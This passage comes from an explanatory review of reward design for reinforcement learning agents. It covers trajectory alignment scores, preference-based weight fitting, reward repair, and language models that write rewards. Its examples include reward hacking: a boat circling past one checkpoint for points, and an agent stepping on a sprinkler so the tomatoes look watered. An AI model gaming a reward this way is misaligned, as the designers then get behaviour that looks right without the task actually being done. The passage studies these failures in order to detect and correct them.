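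The true reward was also partly arbitrary. In the delivery task, Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer routes that avoided asphalt and mentioned that crossing grass might use more energy. The true reward gave asphalt a weight of −5, grass −2 and path length −1. Participants had no way of knowing these weights, so a lower correlation may partly mean that they weighed grass against distance differently from the researchers. This makes individual scores hard to interpret, but it affects the comparison between methods less, because all three were scored against the same true reward.

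A program can also tell people what to look for. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use an existing method to detect which features a person's demonstrations left unclear. If somebody shows a robot how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to people, the program discards what it inferred about that distance and keeps what it learned about avoiding a laptop. It then asks the person to compare two movements and explains that the demonstrations left the distance to people unclear.

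In their user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved how well the program recovered the reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. This fits Ratner and colleagues' finding that people do better when they consider fewer trade-offs at once. In studies with 30 people, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that a dialogue guiding them to reflect on an agent's behaviour made predictions of their judgements 9–12% more accurate.

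But directing people's attention to certain features can lead a program to learn the wrong weight. After an explanation, Merker and colleagues' program assumes that the person's answer depends only on the features the explanation mentioned. If the explanation mentions only the distance from people, and the person rejects a movement because the cup is tilting, the program will attribute the choice to distance.

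## Does checking a reward against example preferences help designers?

A designer can check a reward against preferences without training an agent. The designer collects some good and bad runs, finds out which ones a person prefers, and calculates whether those runs have higher returns. In two studies, each with 11 practitioners, people ended up with better rewards when they saw the result as a single number. The first study is fairly convincing, but participants only had to choose between finished rewards. Although the task in the second study was closer to real reward design, its main result could be due to chance.

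### Rewards as rankings

A reward function and a discount factor together rank all trajectories by their return. The discount factor can change the order. In Knox's example, one route gives 1 point now and another gives 2 points a step later. The first route has the higher return if the discount factor is below 0.5, and the second does if it is above 0.5. The same calculation ranks gambles, such as a drive with a 10% chance of a crash, by their average return.

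Knox calls a reward perfectly aligned if its ranking of outcomes, including gambles, matches that of the person it is meant to serve. Nobody can check every pair of outcomes, but a single pair can show that a reward is misaligned, if everyone agrees which run is better and the worse run has the higher return. Knox and James MacGlashan described this yes-or-no test in a 2024 paper, and the driving audit used it to compare a crash with a parked car.

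The test is good at exposing flaws, but it gives a designer little guidance while tuning. If a reward puts five pairs in the wrong order and a new weight fixes four of them, the reward still fails the test.

### From a verdict to a score

Muslimani, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, proposed measuring the degree of agreement instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

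TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score leaves out pairs tied in both. Without ties, the score is (P − Q) / (P + Q).

The boat race from earlier, with 10 points for finishing and 1 for each checkpoint, shows how this works. Suppose the designer ranks six runs:

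| Run | Designer's rank | Return | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| finishes after 8 checkpoints | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| runs out of time after 6 checkpoints | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| runs out of time after 4 checkpoints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| circles past one checkpoint 40 times | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| hits the bank after 1 checkpoint | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| hits the bank at the start | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Six runs make 15 pairs. The two rankings agree on 12 and disagree on 3, so the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. All three disagreements involve the circling boat, which has the highest return, so an agent that optimizes this reward well will circle. A reward that reversed the order of only the bottom three runs would also score 0.6, but an agent trained on it would race.

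A reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise ranks 5 pairs as the designer does and ties the other 10. Its score is 5 / √(15 × 5) ≈ 0.58, slightly lower than the score of the reward that makes the boat circle, even though the best policy under the finishing reward does finish the race. This is partly deliberate, because Muslimani and colleagues want the score to depend on how a reward ranks mediocre behaviour, which matters for agents that learn while in use. But a designer who wants to know what a fully trained agent will do should also look at which run has the highest return.

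If the designer hadn't thought of circling, the list would contain only the other five runs, and the score would be a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking different kinds of runs, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards.

### When the score stays the same

A useful score shouldn't change when a designer rewrites a reward without changing its meaning. Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC stays the same when a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number or, in tasks that never end, adds a constant to every reward.

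Potential-based shaping also leaves the score unchanged, but only if the runs in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from a run's return. Suppose one run has a return of 10 and starts where the potential is 8, while another has a return of 5 and starts where the potential is 0. Shaping changes their returns to 2 and 5, which reverses their order.

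Muslimani and colleagues also tested how many runs a person would need to rank. They scored 54 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid game about food and water, using different numbers of runs. Scores based on 12 runs had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200 runs, and with 25 runs the correlation rose to 0.93. Ranking 12 runs takes a modest amount of work and provides 66 pairs of runs.

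However, the researchers used one layout for all these runs, with the food and water in neighbouring corners, so that every run would have the same start. A list like this can miss a reward that fails only in other layouts, such as participant P23's, which fails when the food is far away.

### Choosing between finished rewards

In their user study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. All 11 had done research in reinforcement learning, and each made four choices in each of three conditions. Every condition showed the two rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, with video clips. One condition showed only these, another added each reward's TAC, and the third added the TAC and a chart of where the rankings differed.

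A choice counted as good if agents trained on the chosen reward avoided hunger better than agents trained on the other. The researchers averaged the results over three learning algorithms and a range of settings, which reduces the risk that a reward did better only because it suited one setup.

| Condition | Good choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 11.0 minutes |
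| with TAC | 93% | 1.96 | 5.6 minutes |
| with TAC and chart | 95% | 1.83 | 6.6 minutes |

The differences in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The times also exclude the time spent ranking the runs. Eight of the 11 participants liked the version with the chart best, and some said it showed them which runs were out of order.

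The poor result without the score is striking because guessing would have been right half the time and one reward usually performed far better than the other. In 11 of the 12 published pairs, agents trained on the better reward averaged 30 to 52 steps without hunger per run, compared with fewer than 2 for the worse one. The rewards in one pair differed only in whether the agent got 0 or 1.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. In all 11 pairs, the worse reward gave a positive number for that state, the same flaw as in P23's reward. A practitioner who knew to look for this could have chosen correctly almost every time without a score.

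The improvement with TAC is less surprising. The researchers generated the expert's ranking from the number of steps without hunger, rather than getting it from a person, and they used the same measure to decide which choices were good. Participants therefore saw a number based on the right answer, and they probably did well by picking the reward with the higher number. The study shows that TAC can summarize a correct ranking in a form people can use, but not how well this works with a person's own ranking, which may contain mistakes.

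### Setting eight weights by hand

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested the score on a harder task. Its 11 participants, all practitioners with advanced degrees, set eight weights for Lunar Lander, where the goal is to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad between two flags. Four of the weighted features measured step-to-step changes in distance to the pad, speed, tilt and the number of legs touching the ground. The other four recorded side engine use, main engine use, a crash and a safe landing.

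One of the study's authors acted as the domain expert and picked the better clip in 148 pairs. Participants watched 15 of these pairs, chosen at random, and tried to find weights that agreed with the expert's choices. After every change, they saw the return of each clip under their new weights. Six people also saw the TAC and five did not. Those five could still count the matches themselves, so the comparison mainly tests whether a summary number helps.

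The researchers trained agents on each person's final reward only after the session. They ran 125 test landings per reward and counted a landing as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

Rewards from the group with the score led to an average success rate of 63%, compared with 20% for the other group. The group with the score also reported a lower workload, 2.81 against 4.07. Part of that difference may be reassurance, since the questionnaire also asked people how successful they felt. They still made an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without the score. Individuals made anywhere from 5 to 89.

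### Similar scores, different landings

The published weights are the ones people settled on. The table leaves out speed, tilt and leg contact. The distance feature is the change in distance to the pad, so a negative weight rewards approaching it.

| TAC | Saw the score? | Distance | Side engine, main engine | Crash | Safe landing | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | −100 | 0, 0 | −50 | 10,000 | 99% |
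| 0.76 | yes | −10 | −0.1, −0.05 | −25 | 78 | 100% |
| 0.75 | yes | −2 | −0.01, −0.05 | −5 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 0.73 | yes | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 0.68 | no | −1 | −0.1, −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.64 | no | −2,000 | −1, −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 0.62 | yes | −1 | 0, 0 | −10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.61 | no | −0.4 | −0.25, −0.1 | −2 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 3 | 0, 0 | −5 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 1 | 0.05, 0.05 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
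| 0.24 | no | −55.5 | 5, 1 | 20 | 100 | 0% |

The weights for a safe landing run from 5 to 10,000. The disagreement is smaller than this range suggests, because only the ratios between weights matter, but the ratios also vary widely. In the four rewards with a success rate of at least 99%, the weight on landing is 0.5 to 100 times the size of the weight on distance. Such a wide range of ratios may work partly because the distance feature measures change in distance, so it acts much like potential-based shaping.

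TAC did identify the worst mistakes. The three lowest-scoring rewards each have a weight with the wrong sign, so two reward moving away from the pad and the third rewards crashing. One of the participants who chose these rewards could see a score of 0.42 and still stopped after 16 adjustments.

In the middle of the table, the score is a weak predictor of behaviour. Rewards that score between 0.61 and 0.75 have success rates from 0% to 100%. If we apply the TAC formula to the 11 rewards themselves, comparing their order by score with their order by success rate, we get about 0.51.

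The most instructive pair of rewards scored 0.68 and 0.62. Both give −1 for distance, 1 for leg contact, −10 for a crash and 10 for a safe landing, yet the agent trained on the higher-scoring reward never landed on the pad, while the other agent always did. The main differences are that the higher-scoring reward has a larger tilt penalty and subtracts 0.1 per step for each engine. A safe landing is worth 20 points more than a crash, but running both engines for 100 steps loses 20 points. An agent could therefore do better by crashing early than by flying carefully.

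The reward that scored 0.61 has a similar problem, because the penalty for running both engines adds up to the difference between landing and crashing after about 290 steps. For the other rewards that penalize engine use, this takes at least 680 steps. This explanation comes from looking at the results afterwards and rests on a handful of rewards, but it fits the familiar pattern of small per-step amounts adding up.

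It would also explain how a reward that never led to a landing on the pad could score fairly well. When both clips showed failures, the expert preferred a quick crash that saved fuel to a crash after a long hover. An engine penalty helps a reward rank such pairs as the expert did. TAC gives each of these pairs the same weight as a pair that compares a landing with a crash, although ranking a landing above a crash matters far more for the finished agent.

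The reward that scored 0.73 gives points only for a safe landing. It ties any two clips in which the lander fails, and the score penalizes ties less than reversals. Two features may explain its low success rate. The reward is sparse, and it gives points for a safe landing anywhere, not only on the pad.

### Could the difference be luck?

With groups of six and five, one person can change the result a lot. The test for landing success gave p = 0.042, but it was one-sided, so it checked only whether having the score helped. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three of the six participants with the score and one of the five without it produced a reward that worked at least 99% of the time. If the score made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise about 35% of the time. The evidence for the workload result is stronger, since a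 two-sided test would give p of about 0.04.

The participants with the score also rated themselves as somewhat more experienced in reward design (5.8 versus 5.0 on a 7-point scale). The difference was not statistically significant, but with such small groups, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants who saw the score may also have done better because it contained extra information. With 15 pairs and no ties, TAC can only take values such as 0.6, 0.73 and 0.87. Many of the final scores fall between these values, and rewards with this many features rarely produce exact ties, so the researchers probably calculated the final scores from all 148 pairs. If participants saw a score based on all 148 pairs while tuning, it reflected 133 pairs that the other group knew nothing about, and their advantage wouldn't come only from having a summary.

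The success rates also depend on the training method, and the researchers used only one algorithm, so a success rate of 0% doesn't prove that a reward describes the task wrongly. The algorithm could learn the task from these eight features, since training with the game's default weights led to a landing on the pad every time.

In both studies, the preferences belonged to someone other than the designer. This is realistic when an engineer works with a specialist, such as a doctor or a racing driver, but the studies therefore tested whether people can match preferences they are given. A designer working alone also has to supply the ranking, and might overlook the same outcomes there as in the reward. The Lunar Lander study also used only one expert, who had helped design the study. Another expert might have preferred hovering to a quick crash, which would have changed the scores.

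### Why a perfect score leaves the weights open

None of the 11 participants reached a score of 1, but even that wouldn't have determined the weights. For a linear reward without discounting, a preference for run A over run B says only that

w₁ · (a₁ − b₁) + w₂ · (a₂ − b₂) + ... > 0

where the a's and b's are the feature totals of the two runs. As Shi and Knox explain, each such preference rules out the weights on one side of a boundary and leaves everything on the other side. After several preferences, what remains is a whole region of weights that fit every answer.

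The restaurant robot's designer cares about time and broken glasses. They prefer a run of 12 minutes with one broken glass to a run of 20 minutes with none, so they consider a broken glass less bad than an 8-minute delay. They also prefer 14 minutes with no broken glass to 12 minutes with one, so they consider a broken glass worse than a 2-minute delay. Every reward that treats a broken glass as equivalent to a delay of between 2 and 8 minutes gets a perfect score on these two pairs. But if the robot can save 5 minutes by breaking a glass, some of those rewards favour breaking it and others don't.

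A reward with two weights has only one unknown ratio, but Lunar Lander's eight weights have seven, and 15 pairs of clips may leave a wide range of possible values for each. Having a computer choose the weights doesn't remove this ambiguity. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also introduces Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the score that a program can maximize by adjusting the weights. The paper proves that, in the limit where Soft-TAC becomes TAC, the rewards that order every labelled pair correctly, and only those, tie for the best score, provided the labels contain no errors and such a reward exists.

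A designer learns especially little from clips about how bad a crash is. As in the driving example, comparing definite outcomes can't show whether a large crash penalty should be even larger. To narrow down the penalty, the designer would have to include gambles in the comparisons, such as a faster descent that ends in a crash one time in ten.

The choice of pairs therefore matters as well as their number. If the restaurant designer were asked whether one broken glass is worse than 5 extra minutes, either answer would halve the remaining range.

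## Can preferences or plain-language instructions replace hand-set weights?

A program can calculate weights from a set of comparisons, so a designer doesn't have to adjust them by hand until they fit. A language model can also write a whole reward from a description of the task. Both approaches have done well in simulations, but in most of these experiments a formula or a language model answered in place of the person who would answer in real use. Studies that asked people to compare behaviour found that their answers don't always mean what the programs assume.

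### Fitting weights to comparisons

Programs that learn from comparisons usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that the more run A's return exceeds run B's, the more likely a person is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) and R(B) are the returns under the person's true reward. If they are equal, the probability that the person picks A is 50%, and if A's return is 3 points higher, it is 95%. This is a special case of the formula that inverse reward design uses for designers, with β = 1 and only two options. To fit the weights, the program looks for values that make the person's full set of answers most probable.

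The restaurant robot's designer gave two answers, first that a broken glass is less bad than an 8-minute delay and then that it is worse than a 2-minute delay. If each minute loses 1 point, the model gives these probabilities:

| Points lost per glass | First answer | Second answer | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.9997 | 0.12 |

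The best fit is 5 minutes per glass, halfway between 2 and 8. A designer who thinks a glass is worth 3 minutes would probably have given the same answers, so the fitted number seems more precise than the evidence supports.

Doubling both weights raises the probability of the two answers from 0.91 to 0.995 but doesn't change how the reward ranks any runs. If a person's answers never conflict, the program can keep improving the fit by scaling up the weights, so it needs a limit on their size. If some answers conflict, the best fit has smaller weights, which is equivalent to assuming that the person answers less reliably.

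*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* found that tuning rewards by hand was laborious even with a score to guide it. Its automatic fitting method, Soft-TAC, matched or outperformed competing methods in four environments.

### Cutting away the weights that don't fit

Shi and Knox treat each answer as a strict constraint instead of using probabilities. Their program selects the question whose answer would halve the region of weights that still fit the previous answers.

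With two features, the region is easy to draw. Suppose the penalties per minute and per glass each lie between 0 and 1, so each pair of penalties is a point in a square. All the points on a straight line from the zero corner have the same ratio of penalties, so they rank runs identically. The first question corresponds to the line from that corner through the centre of the square, along which the two penalties are equal. The designer's answer rules out everything on one side of the line, leaving a triangle. The next question corresponds to the line from the same corner through the centre of that triangle.

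If the designer thinks a glass is worth 5 minutes, the first four questions go as follows:

| Would you break a glass to save... | Answer | A glass is worth | Share of the square left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute? | no | more than 1 minute | 1/2 |
| 2 minutes? | no | more than 2 minutes | 1/4 |
| 4 minutes? | no | more than 4 minutes | 1/8 |
| 8 minutes? | yes | 4 to 8 minutes | 1/16 |

With more features, each answer cuts the region along a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and finding a good cut takes more calculation. Shi and Knox use existing optimization methods that need O(n log κ) questions, which means that the number grows at most in proportion to n log κ. Here n is the number of features and

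κ = nR / ε

where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept in the weights. For Lunar Lander's eight weights, with R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log₂ κ is about 77. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises it to about 104. These are not actual numbers of questions, because the bound leaves out a constant factor, but they show that ten times the precision takes only about a third more questions.

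The logarithm is especially useful when weights differ enormously. In the driving audit, a sensible crash penalty could be 100 million times the reward for a metre of progress. If the crash weight is 1, the weight per metre is 0.00000001, so ε has to be around a billionth. With four features, an ε that small takes less than four times as many questions as an ε of 0.01.

The program can ask such questions without training an agent or waiting for a simulated car to crash, because it invents the runs. It needs only each run's feature totals, such as 50,000 km of driving and one crash, and it can round the numbers to make them easier to read. But people may find it hard to compare two lists of totals for runs they have never watched.

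Mistakes are a more serious problem. Shi and Knox's program never asks a question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can't contradict each other. They count this as an advantage, but it also means the program can't detect a mistake. Suppose the designer who values a glass at 5 minutes accidentally says yes to the second question. The program then concludes that a glass is worth between 1 and 2 minutes and never asks about longer times. Even if every later answer is right, its estimate can only rise toward 2 minutes. A program that uses the Bradley-Terry model could recover by asking more questions, because it treats every answer as possibly wrong.

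### Finding the objectives and features

In Shi and Knox's method, the designer decides what to measure before fitting any weights. The designer identifies the fundamental objectives by asking why each goal matters, then chooses one or more outcome variables for each objective. Travel time, for example, is measured as the duration of the trip in seconds, and passenger comfort as a satisfaction rating. If no measurement exists for an objective, the designer splits it into more concrete parts. If an agent could easily game a measurement, the designer adds others, so that the agent would have to behave roughly as it should to game them all at once.

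To remove overlap, the designer next draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and gives each measurement a cost. A measurement is covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. Shi and Knox prove that finding the selection with the lowest total cost that covers everything important is equivalent to a standard problem about cutting paths through a network, which computers can solve quickly.

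A linear reward may still be unable to express a covered measurement. Suppose that route length and speed together determine trip time and are easier to measure. The program would select length and speed and drop trip time. But trip time is length divided by speed, which no weighted sum of the two can match for every trip. The car would also gain or lose reward for speed itself, much as it would for the driving habits that the audit criticized. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep trip time as a feature.

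The paper offers a method and proofs but no experiments, and no study has had people answer the method's questions. Shi and Knox leave building an interactive system for non-experts to future work.

### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward from scratch discards whatever the designer got right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the proxy and adds a correction g:

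new reward = proxy reward + g

The correction is a neural network that gives a number for each step. In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward and asks for comparisons between its runs and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It then fits g to all the comparisons so far by making the following sum small:

- the Bradley-Terry loss, which is smaller when the new reward makes the person's answers more probable
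- a penalty on any correction to either run in pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly
- a penalty on any correction to the preferred run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly

The last penalty favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising the reward for the preferred one. In the boat race, the proxy gives 40 points for circling and 18 for racing. Adding 23 points to the racing run would put the two in the right order, but the penalty favours taking 23 from the circling run instead. This fits Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' view that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. The penalty also matters because the preferred run often comes from a mediocre reference policy, and without the two penalties the program raised the reward for some of that policy's poor actions.

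The penalty for pairs already in the right order is more questionable, because a proxy can rank a safe trip above a crash and still subtract far too little reward for the crash. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly address this by weakening both penalties in later rounds.

They tested the method on Pan and colleagues' pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid, stepping on a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, which earns proxy reward but no true reward. They mainly compared the method with a program that learned the whole reward from preferences and could also use runs from the reference policy.

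After two updates, the repaired rewards led to much better performance than every alternative in three of the four environments, and in the fourth, traffic, they did about as well as learning from scratch. Within the number of comparisons allowed, repair ended up matching or beating the alternatives in all four. Learning from scratch sometimes caught up, but its results often rose and fell between rounds, so a designer who couldn't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop. Each result averages only three training runs, although repair's advantage was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic.

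Repair still worked when the reference policy was untrained and when the proxy gave too little reward to good behaviour. But in the glucose task, training an agent for much longer on the repaired reward made the true results worse.

The researchers generated all the comparison answers from the true reward instead of asking people. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, which the program also assumed. They explain that hiring experts to make so many comparisons would have cost too much, which suggests that cost would also be an obstacle in real use. A repaired reward is also harder to inspect than a hand-written one, because part of it is a neural network with no readable weights.

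### Language models that write and tune rewards

A language model can write the reward function as code. *Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to propose rewards, trained agents on them, and gave GPT-4 the results so that it could improve the code. The rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac set of robot simulations and on 15 of the 20 tasks in the Dexterity set. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac tasks.

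Most of *Eureka*'s rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, even when they led to better performance. This fits the earlier evidence that designers choose many of the numbers in a reward to help an agent learn, since very different numbers can serve that purpose. *Eureka* automated trial and error, but it needed a separate measure of success to choose between its rewards, and people still had to define that measure.

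In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) used a language model only to choose weights. OpenAI's o3 and one human expert each set the weights for a racing car that had to complete laps quickly. The reward had terms for speed, leaving the track, position across the road and following a set line. After each round of training, o3 and the expert received a written summary of the results and proposed new weights.

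| Round | Laps completed with o3's weights | Laps completed with the expert's weights |
|---|---|---|
| first guess | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The language model improved faster, but the expert found the best weights. The expert's results collapsed in the last round, which shows that a large change can ruin a reward that worked. In practice, a designer would keep the weights from round 4. The expert also couldn't watch the car, as most designers do to judge their rewards. With one expert and one track, the study can't show whether language models generally tune weights better than people.

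### Writing a reward or answering questions about it

Both *Eureka* and the method from Afonso and colleagues learn from trained agents. If training is too slow or dangerous, a designer could instead ask a language model for a finished reward, or fit the weights to the model's comparisons of outcomes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests both options with Gemini 3 and calls the second EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification).

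EARS begins with a conversation between two copies of the model, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. They agree on a small set of features, write code to measure them and guess the range of each feature's total over a run. The program then creates pairs of hypothetical runs by drawing totals from these ranges. The runs in each pair differ in at most two features, so that they are easier to compare. The program asks about the pair whose ranking varies most among the weights that fit the earlier answers, and refits the weights after each new answer.

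The researchers tested two true rewards in each of the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations. For each reward, a language model wrote a realistic description, meant to resemble what a careful person might write, and a more detailed description based on the reward's code. The detailed description included exchange rates. In one pandemic task, for example, having another 1% of the population critically ill was as bad as imposing the strictest lockdown.

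The table shows the TAC for four of the six true rewards. It measures how well each new reward ranked 500 simulated runs.

| True reward | Realistic description: direct | Realistic description: EARS | Detailed description: direct | Detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glucose, mainly health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| glucose, mainly cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
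| traffic, average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Direct writing worked well for average speed, which involved no trade-offs. It did badly on the glucose reward for health risk, even with the detailed description. Fitted weights did much better on that reward, but each figure averages only three attempts, and the 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29.

The other two true rewards were harder. The pandemic one added a political penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are low, and the traffic one balanced speed against safe gaps and smooth driving. With the detailed descriptions, EARS scored only 0.32 and 0.20, though it still beat direct writing. With the realistic ones, it scored close to zero on traffic, where direct writing scored 0.27. On the pandemic, neither method did well, and they differed by less than their standard errors.

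The weak pandemic result seems to come from the model's answers more than from its features. When the researchers generated 2,000 answers from the true reward instead, EARS scored 0.73 on the same task. That score is somewhat inflated, because the true reward couldn't score invented totals and the researchers fitted a substitute to the same runs they later used for the test.

When the program used the simulator's raw measurements instead of the features from the conversation, its scores on the two glucose rewards fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. Many of the raw measurements were irrelevant to the goal, and the program wasted questions on them.

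The guessed ranges could also cause trouble. EARS usually multiplies the range for one step by the length of the run, so a share of the population, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step, gets a range of 0 to 192 over 192 steps. Few real outbreaks would come near the top of that range. A person asked about runs in that range would have the same difficulty as a designer answering a swing question about the wrong range.

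No people took part in these tests either. The answers came from the true reward or from Gemini 3, and the descriptions came from a language model that had access to the true reward or a summary of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be able to judge runs that could never happen. Giving 2,000 answers would also take a person more than five hours at 10 seconds each. And because training was so expensive, they didn't train agents on the finished rewards, even though a reward with a TAC of 0.85 can still give its highest return to the wrong behaviour.

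### People rating the finished agents

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, trained agents on rewards written by a language model and asked people to judge them. Each agent had a high-level policy that chose the next subtask, such as fetching a supply, and a low-level policy that chose individual movements. GPT-4o wrote either one reward for the whole agent or a separate reward for each level. The researchers also gave it the approximate size of the existing task reward, so that the new terms would be large enough to affect behaviour without outweighing the task reward.

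In Rescue World, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and to avoid danger zones while carrying anything. In the kitchen task, it had to chop ingredients in a given order. Thirty people recruited online, half for each task, watched videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent followed the written instructions.

| Instruction | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
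|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type of supply first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World: all instructions | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| kitchen: chop in the given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The ordinary reward could not express the supply rule because its inputs didn't include what the agent had already delivered. Abel and colleagues' example of always moving in the same direction has the same problem. The Rescue World result therefore mainly shows that a reward needs the right information.

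The kitchen result is more relevant to reward writing. An ordinary reward could express the chopping order, but the code had to determine from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one of the model's attempts got this right. The model usually succeeded when named subtasks were available.

The participants didn't write the instructions or choose any weights, and they saw only agents that had completed the task. Their ratings are good evidence that the two-level agents followed the instructions, but they don't show whether people can write instructions that capture what they want, particularly when two aims conflict. The study's rules were about order and avoidance, so following them required few fine judgements about how much of one outcome to give up for another.

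### What people's preferences mean

Fitting weights to comparisons avoids asking people for numbers, but the weights can be wrong if the fitting relies on a mistaken assumption about how people compare runs. Many programs show people short clips and fit the weights as if people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this assumption seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

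Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. If actions have predictable results, they measure this by the clip's regret:

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

V is the best return available from a state. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 1. The car in the first clip starts in safety, where V is 0, and ends where a crash is unavoidable, where V is −100. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The car in the second clip starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome, so V is −1, and it ends in safety. Its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. Someone who judges by regret would almost certainly choose the second clip, but the Bradley-Terry model based on summed rewards gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen.

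A program will misinterpret people's answers if it is built on the wrong assumption about what kind of judgement they are making. For example, if a person says the second clip is better, the program might infer that scraping a wall is good.

Summed rewards also leave out information that matters in tasks that can end early, where adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. If people judge clips by their summed reward, no number of comparisons between equally long clips can reveal the constant, because it changes both sums by the same amount. Knox and colleagues found that programs based on summed rewards performed catastrophically in such tasks unless the researchers added a workaround. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret would reveal which policies are best.

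To find out how people judge clips, the researchers recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a grid, including its rewards. The regret model predicted the participants' preferences better than the summed-reward model, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. However, the regret model makes its own demanding assumption that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely to hold when they know little about the task.

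Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the first experiment, 39 people could see each clip's summed reward, 43 could see its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but the answers from both groups that saw a number fitted the corresponding preference model significantly better.

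A real designer couldn't display those numbers, because calculating them requires the true reward. The researchers therefore trained other participants to judge clips by one of the two measures, with 10 people in each group. Both kinds of training also brought answers closer to the intended model, but only training in regret led to better learned rewards.

To be useful, the training also had to carry over to new tasks. Participants learned a method in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game. Those trained in summed rewards still used what they had learned, but those trained in regret did not. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult method and then a new game tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted the answers, but the effect was significant only for some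 models and settings.

These experiments with real people show that the same goal can produce different preferences, depending on training and on what the screen displays. Because the participants had learned the true reward beforehand, the experiments couldn't test how consistently people answer when they have to work out for themselves what they want.

Comparing complete runs avoids part of the problem. If two runs start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no chance, the one with the higher return also has the lower regret, so both models predict the same preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose complete runs for their repair experiments partly for this reason. But a preference between two long runs gives the program little information about which steps made one of them worse. In the glucose simulation, a single answer covered 5,760 steps.

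## How are reward weights chosen when language models are trained?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers add several reward signals together to get the score, and they choose how much each signal counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists things these signals are meant to measure, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Some signals are themselves weighted sums, because they score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria to which developers assign points.

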